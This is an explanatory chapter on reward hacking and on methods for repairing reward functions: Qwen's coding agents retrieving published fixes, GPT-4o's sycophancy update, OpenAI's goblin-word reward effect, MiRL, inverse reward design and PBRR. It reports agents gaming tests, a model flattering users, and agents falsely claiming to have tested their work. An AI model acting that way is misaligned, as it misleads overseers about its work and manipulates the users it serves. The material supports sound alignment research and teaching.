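*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the Qwen developers trained agents to repair real software, rewarding them when the tests passed. Some agents searched for the published repair instead of working it out. Attempts in which they retrieved it passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. Some tests were also unfair to honest solutions. For instance, a test could require the output to contain a spelling mistake from the original program.

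The Qwen team used another language model to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored the steps agents took as well as the finished code. Across three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. If both are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so a designer who looked only at test results would have thought the agents had got worse.

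These figures come from the team that built the system, and no outsider seems to have checked them. The team doesn't regard the fix as permanent. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep improving the checks alongside it. A verifiable reward can need the same repeated patching as a hand-written reward for a robot.

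### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

Chatbot developers also need to reward qualities that no test can measure, such as tact. They usually combine several reward signals, which can interfere with one another.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers.

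Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI says that each change it made looked beneficial on its own, but believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one. The designer adds a new signal that scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher, with a weight of 0.3. The frank answer still leads by 0.18. A second signal like it cuts the lead to 0.06, and a third puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.06. Any one of these signals added alone would leave the frank answer ahead, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its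 weights, and not all its changes were reward terms. Similarly, the NetHack agents learned to hallucinate when Klissarov and colleagues combined two rewards that had each seemed acceptable alone.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials use measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward, so this one was poorly suited to finding a fault in that signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

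By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when a model's metrics are good.

### A reward for a playful style

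A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit didn't seem worrying at first, but it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came from responses using "Nerdy", a personality option that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

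OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for the Nerdy style. Its researchers compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. Nobody had intended to reward the words, but they tended to appear in the playful style, just as preferred answers tended to be longer in the data that Singhal and colleagues studied.

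The designers applied the reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions. But as creatures became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. The same neural network produces both kinds of response, so a reward applied only in one situation can also change behaviour in others.

The reward made the model mention creatures more often, and OpenAI included some of the resulting text in the examples that the model learned to imitate during later supervised training. The model then mentioned creatures even more readily, and the habit became more persistent. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

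OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered text with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the reward's effects were already in the data, so removing the reward wasn't enough. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI removed that option. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress these mentions when the model was used in Codex.

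Both accounts come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't examine the reward signals or repeat the training. The goblin explanation has more evidence, since OpenAI could measure how one reward scored particular words. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave an early assessment of several changes it had made together and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects.

### Rewarding a model for avoiding its own mistakes

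An added term can also work well. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to carry out computer tasks, such as finding and moving duplicate photos, by typing commands. The usual reward is 1 if the finished work passes the tests and 0 otherwise. But a model that falsely claims to have tested its work still gets the reward if the work happens to be right, so training can reinforce such claims.

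Tian and colleagues counted the mistakes of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, before they changed the reward. As it attempted 2,017 tasks, a larger language model flagged steps that were likely to lead to failure and corrected them so that the attempt could continue. Another model sorted the 12,746 flagged steps into types, eight of which covered 52.1 per cent of the steps. The most common type was false claims about tests. Others included commands that couldn't run and repeated attempts that didn't fix the cause of an error.

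They then started training attempts from points just before one of these mistakes. A language model judged from the next five steps whether the agent had avoided the mistake. The agent earned a reward only if it avoided the mistake and passed the tests. The table compares this rule with the more common approach of adding the two rewards.

| Attempt | Tests only | Sum of both rewards | Both required |
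|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, avoids the mistake | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes the tests, makes the mistake | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails the tests, avoids the mistake | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails the tests, makes the mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two rewards are added, an agent could earn 1 by behaving carefully for five steps and then giving up. If the rule requires both careful behaviour and success, the agent can't earn the new term separately, so the term can't lead it away from the task the way the bonus for riding towards the goal did in the bicycle example. The new term can only remove reward from attempts that would otherwise have earned it. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o, by contrast, could raise the score of an answer that the primary signal ranked lower.

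Tian and colleagues tested each part of the method on two benchmarks of command-line tasks. The figures are average scores in per cent.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only, 189 random tasks | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| Tests only, 189 tasks where the mistakes occurred | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| The same tasks, starting just before a mistake | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| The same, with the reward for avoiding the mistake | 51.8 | 21.3 |
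| Tests only, drawing on 14,600 tasks | 47.4 | 20.6 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of the new reward term most directly, because the tasks and starting points are the same. The term added 6.5 points on the first benchmark and 3.3 on the second. The full method also did better on the first benchmark than training on the much larger set of tasks, with about a third as many attempts. The two were close on the second benchmark. Tian and colleagues ran the evaluation 16 more times and got 21.1 per cent against 20.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

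The model also made fewer of the mistakes. On new examples, it made false claims about tests 8.1 per cent of the time, down from 26.7 per cent before training. The rate fell similarly, from 29.8 to 11.7 per cent, when measured by a different judge not used in training, which suggests that the model had not learned only to satisfy the first judge. The model trained on the larger set with the tests alone hardly improved, with rates of 22.5 and 28.4 per cent from the two judges. It also printed binary files as text, which fills the screen with gibberish, about five times as often as before training. For the model trained with the extra term, that rate stayed at about 5 per cent.

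The stricter reward is also sparser. In 42.2 per cent of groups, every attempt got 0, so the model learned nothing from them. The figure was 27.3 per cent when it trained on random tasks with the tests alone, though the harder tasks explain much of that difference. The method also takes more work to prepare, since other language models have to find the mistakes and judge the attempts.

Tian and colleagues trained one small base model once with each method, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They chose which saved version of each model to evaluate by its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, which probably makes the scores on that benchmark a little too high. They also didn't try adding the two rewards together instead of requiring both, so the experiment shows that the extra term helped but not how much of its success came from the way they combined it with the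 tests.

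## Methods for correcting a faulty reward

A sound correction uses evidence about the true objective and works in settings other than the one that prompted it. Tian and colleagues counted their model's errors before they changed its reward, and they checked the result on new examples. A designer who penalises whatever she saw in the last video knows only that one behaviour was bad, and she usually tests her patch in the setting where she saw it. The cleaning robot's penalty for broken pots meets both conditions, but its penalty for dropping litter is an ad hoc patch.

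### Inverse reward design

Some faults appear only after training, when a robot encounters something its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. Her reward works well on training maps of grass and dirt, but it has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight across any lava it later encounters.

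Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wanted on the training maps. Her reward is good evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, but it gives no information about her preferences on lava, because a reward with a huge lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, which had no lava.

To turn this into a calculation, describe each run by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on each terrain. The return is w·φ, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true weights, on the training maps. The probability that her true weights are w is then

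P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward, and φ̃ is the average feature vector of the robot's training runs under that reward. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so weights that score all behaviour highly gain no advantage.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one with 4 steps on grass and one with 6 on dirt. Alice writes a reward of −1 per dirt step and −2 per grass step, so the robot takes the dirt route. Let β be 1, and suppose half the rewards she could have written lead to each route. If this is also her true reward, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8, and she had an 88 per cent chance of writing a reward that leads to the dirt route. If her true reward is −1 per step on either surface, the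 dirt route is still worth −6 but the grass route is worth −4, and the chance was only 12 per cent.

Suppose the new map has a short route with 2 steps on dirt and 2 on lava, and a long route with 8 steps on dirt. Four possible true rewards start out equally likely, and the table shows their probabilities after the robot has taken the written reward into account.

| True reward per step (dirt, grass, lava) | Probability | Return for crossing the lava | Return for going round |
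|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, 0 | 32% | −2 | −8 |
| −1, −2, −20 | 32% | −42 | −8 |
| −1, −2, +20 | 32% | 38 | −8 |
| −1, −1, 0 | 4% | −2 | −8 |

Given the written reward, the last row is very unlikely, but the three values for lava are still equally likely. Crossing has an average return of −2, so a robot that maximised the average would still drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. The worst return is −42 for crossing and −8 for going round, so the robot goes round.

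The tests used simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. With simple terrain indicators, the method avoided lava reliably. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did much worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes classified lava as the target.

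The third row of the table shows that caution can reduce the robot's return. If the unfamiliar terrain were worth +20 a step, the robot would give up a return of 38 to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold", and they suggest that it should ask the designer. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. In these experiments the researchers set the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes people make.

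More fundamentally, inverse reward design assumes that the written reward produces the intended behavior in training. The CoastRunners boat circled the lagoon during training, so the method would treat the circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

A later paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), uses the same inference to help designers tune a reward. Correcting a robot's behaviour in one setting can break it in another, so the method lets the designer write a separate reward for each setting, then infers true weights that would explain all of them. In the main studies, on grid maps and with a robot arm, people took 51.4 per cent less time on average than when they wrote a single reward for all settings. In new settings, the robot's shortfall from the best possible true return was 69.8 per cent smaller.

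The advantage was greatest when each setting contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two approaches were about equal. In the grid study, Ratner and colleagues showed the 30 participants the behaviour they had to produce. This tests whether people can find the right numbers for a known behaviour, but a designer may also be unsure what behaviour she wants.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

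When a reward already fails in training, the designer needs evidence from somewhere else. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, get it from people's comparisons of whole runs. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the written reward and adds a correction g, which a neural network learns. It repeats four steps:

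1. Train a policy on the written reward plus g. In the first round g is zero.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person to compare pairs of runs, with one run from each policy.
4. Fit g to all the comparisons collected so far, and start again.

The new policy has just learned to maximise the current reward, so its runs are likely to contain whatever exploit that reward allows. The person can compare them with the reference runs.

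Many different corrections would fit the same comparisons, so PBRR adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

loss = L + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)²

L measures how badly the corrected reward predicts people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The first average covers pairs of runs A and B that the written reward already ranks correctly, and it discourages any change to either run's reward. The second covers pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and it discourages changes only to the reward of the run the person preferred.

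In the motorway example, the written reward was 57 for leaving a car on the slip road and 50 for letting it merge. Suppose a person prefers merging, and the corrected reward has to be 2 points higher for merging, a gap that predicts her choice with 88 per cent confidence. The network could add 9 to the reward for the merging run or subtract 9 from the reward for the run that blocks the slip road. Adding 9 incurs a penalty of 81 times λ₂, while subtracting 9 incurs none, so the network learns to lower the reward for blocking.

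Lowering the bad run's reward also makes the policy more likely to try something new. Suppose the written reward gives behaviours P, Q, R and S scores of 10, 8, 5 and 3. The policy chooses P, the reference policy chooses R, and the person prefers R to P. PBRR lowers P below 5, and the policy moves on to Q. If the network had raised R above 10 instead, the policy would have copied the reference. If Q is the best behaviour, one comparison is enough to find it. In a task of this kind with n behaviours, choosing pairs at random would take n/2 comparisons on average.

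But if S is the best behaviour, PBRR may never find it, because the person prefers Q to R and the correction stops when the written reward already ranks them that way. PBRR works best when the written reward is too high for bad behaviour, as in most of the examples Krakovna and colleagues collected. The two penalties shrink as the written reward ranks more pairs correctly, which leaves some room to correct other kinds of mistake.

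### How well the repair worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on three of the tasks that Pan and colleagues had used and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the insulin task, the written reward was the cost of treatment and the true objective was the patient's health, the reverse of the earlier version.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
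| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Favours cheap treatment over health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR had a much higher true return than every other method tested on three of the four tasks. On the traffic task, it only matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. Two rounds took 722 comparisons on the tomato task and 12,482 on the pandemic task. With the full number of comparisons, PBRR matched or beat every other method on all four tasks.

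On the tomato task, a reward function learned from scratch with 1,800 comparisons rewarded the robot every time it entered a square with a tomato, although only the first visit waters the tomato. The robot kept collecting reward from a single tomato, much as the boat did from its three targets. Further comparisons improved the policy and then made it worse again. Without a separate measure of success, a designer couldn't have told which version to keep.

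Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested each part of PBRR separately. With the ordinary loss, PBRR was less stable and reached lower true returns on every task. The quality of the reference policy mattered little, and even an untrained one gave similar results. The written reward mattered more. When they replaced it with a random neural network on the tomato task, PBRR didn't recover good behaviour, and they recommend learning the reward from scratch in such cases.

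Longer training on the repaired reward kept or improved performance on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually made the insulin policy worse. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

A program made the comparisons in these experiments from the true reward, with some random errors, and no people took part. Performance on the tomato task fell when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a pair once labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 per cent. Human comparisons would also be slow, because each covers a whole run or, for insulin, up to a third of one (1,920 steps). At one minute per comparison, a single round of the pandemic task would take about 104 hours. The researchers also chose the network's settings using runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have.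 They did the same for the methods that learned from scratch, so this probably didn't favour PBRR.

Two theoretical results support the method, under different assumptions. The first limits the total true return lost over T rounds to roughly a multiple of √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It assumes that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires an extra step that sometimes compares other policies, chosen because comparing them would be especially informative. The experiments omitted this step because it is impractical with neural networks, so the result doesn't cover the version tested.

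The second result does cover that version. If two rounds in a row produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes people make no errors and judge each run by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. It also assumes they compare every run the two policies could produce, and that training finds the best policy for each reward. The proof doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is an untrained network.

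### Deriving the reward from stated objectives

PBRR needs a written reward that is at least informative. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how a designer could write one without starting from a guess and patching it.

She begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so the underlying objective is to minimise time. She then finds something measurable for each objective, here the length of the trip in seconds.

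This can produce more measures than the designer needs, so the next step uses a diagram of which measures cause which. A measure is covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. Suppose tyre wear depends only on distance and hard braking, and that tyre wear costs 5 to measure, distance 1 and braking 2. Putting only distance and braking in the reward covers all three measures at a total cost of 3. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest set of measures to include.

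This step could bring back the problem Sutton and Barto warned about, because it can replace an outcome with the means of producing it. The owner cares about worn tyres, but hard braking is sometimes the right way to avoid a crash. The causes may also combine in a way no weighted sum captures, for instance if one violent stop does more damage than ten moderate ones.

The last step is to find the weights by asking the designer to choose between invented trips. Suppose a minute saved is worth between nothing and one dollar to her. She is offered a 30-minute trip for $10 or a 20-minute trip for $15. If she takes the faster one, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to her, and the next question tests 75 cents. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions narrow it to less than a cent. With more terms, the possible weights form a many-dimensional region, and each answer rules out part of it.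 The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms times the logarithm of the precision required.

Shi and Knox offer proofs and known bounds on the number of questions, but no experiments. They haven't trained a policy on a reward made this way or watched anyone use the process. The framework assumes that the designer knows the causal links, that a weighted sum can express what she wants and that she answers consistently. The last assumption is strong. If she chooses the slower trip by mistake, the method rules out every value above 50 cents, and no later answer can restore them. She also gets only questions that her earlier answers leave open, so the contradiction would never show up.

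In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a related method. They had language models propose the reward terms, then fitted the weights to comparisons of imagined runs. In one test, a language model made the comparisons from a written description of the objectives. The researchers scored each reward against the true one with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement.

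When the true objective was the health of a patient on insulin, their method scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for asking a language model to write the whole reward. On a traffic objective that combined speed with safe distances, it scored about 0, below the 0.27 for asking directly. They do not establish whether people could judge imagined runs, some of which may be physically impossible.

### A procedure for correcting a reward

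These results and the earlier failures suggest a sequence of steps for a designer who has found a fault in a reward, though no study has tested the whole sequence.

The designer should first record the true measure of performance separately from the reward. If no formula for it exists, people can judge a fixed sample of runs kept out of training. Pan and colleagues saw true returns fall sharply as proxy returns rose, and in the PBRR experiments several competing methods got worse after more preference comparisons. The reward used in training would not have revealed either problem.

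Before training, a designer can add up the returns of a few whole behaviours and check that the better ones score higher. Knox and colleagues found faults in most published driving rewards this way. Software can help with the comparison by computing a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports that 82 per cent of the eleven practitioners in its study preferred having this score to seeing the reward alone. The behaviours compared should include doing nothing, stopping early and repeating whatever earns partial credit, since learners have exploited all three.

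A designer who changes the reward should change one term at a time and keep the learner's settings fixed. This advice is based on ordinary experimental logic, not a measured benefit. Booth and colleagues found that changing the discount factor alone could reorder thousands of rewards, so a designer who changes it together with a term can't tell which change helped. She also has to test each new term with all the others in place, since the two NetHack rewards caused trouble only in combination.

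Then she should retest in settings she did not use to make the correction. Many of the rewards written for Hungry Thirsty failed only when food and water were in opposite corners. She can also search for difficult settings. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that generates environments where the current reward leads to poor results, and robotics experts confirmed that the behaviour in these environments was undesirable. The method needs a realistic range of environments to draw from, which may be hard to obtain. She should also test with longer training, since the repaired insulin reward failed only after extra training.

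If a second or third penalty only moves the learner to another way of earning the same unwanted reward, the source of that reward is probably the fault, and the designer should change it instead of adding another penalty. For the cleaning robot, that means replacing the reward of 1 per item with a reward for a clean floor, not adding a penalty for emptying the bin. No experiment has shown how many rounds of penalties are too many.
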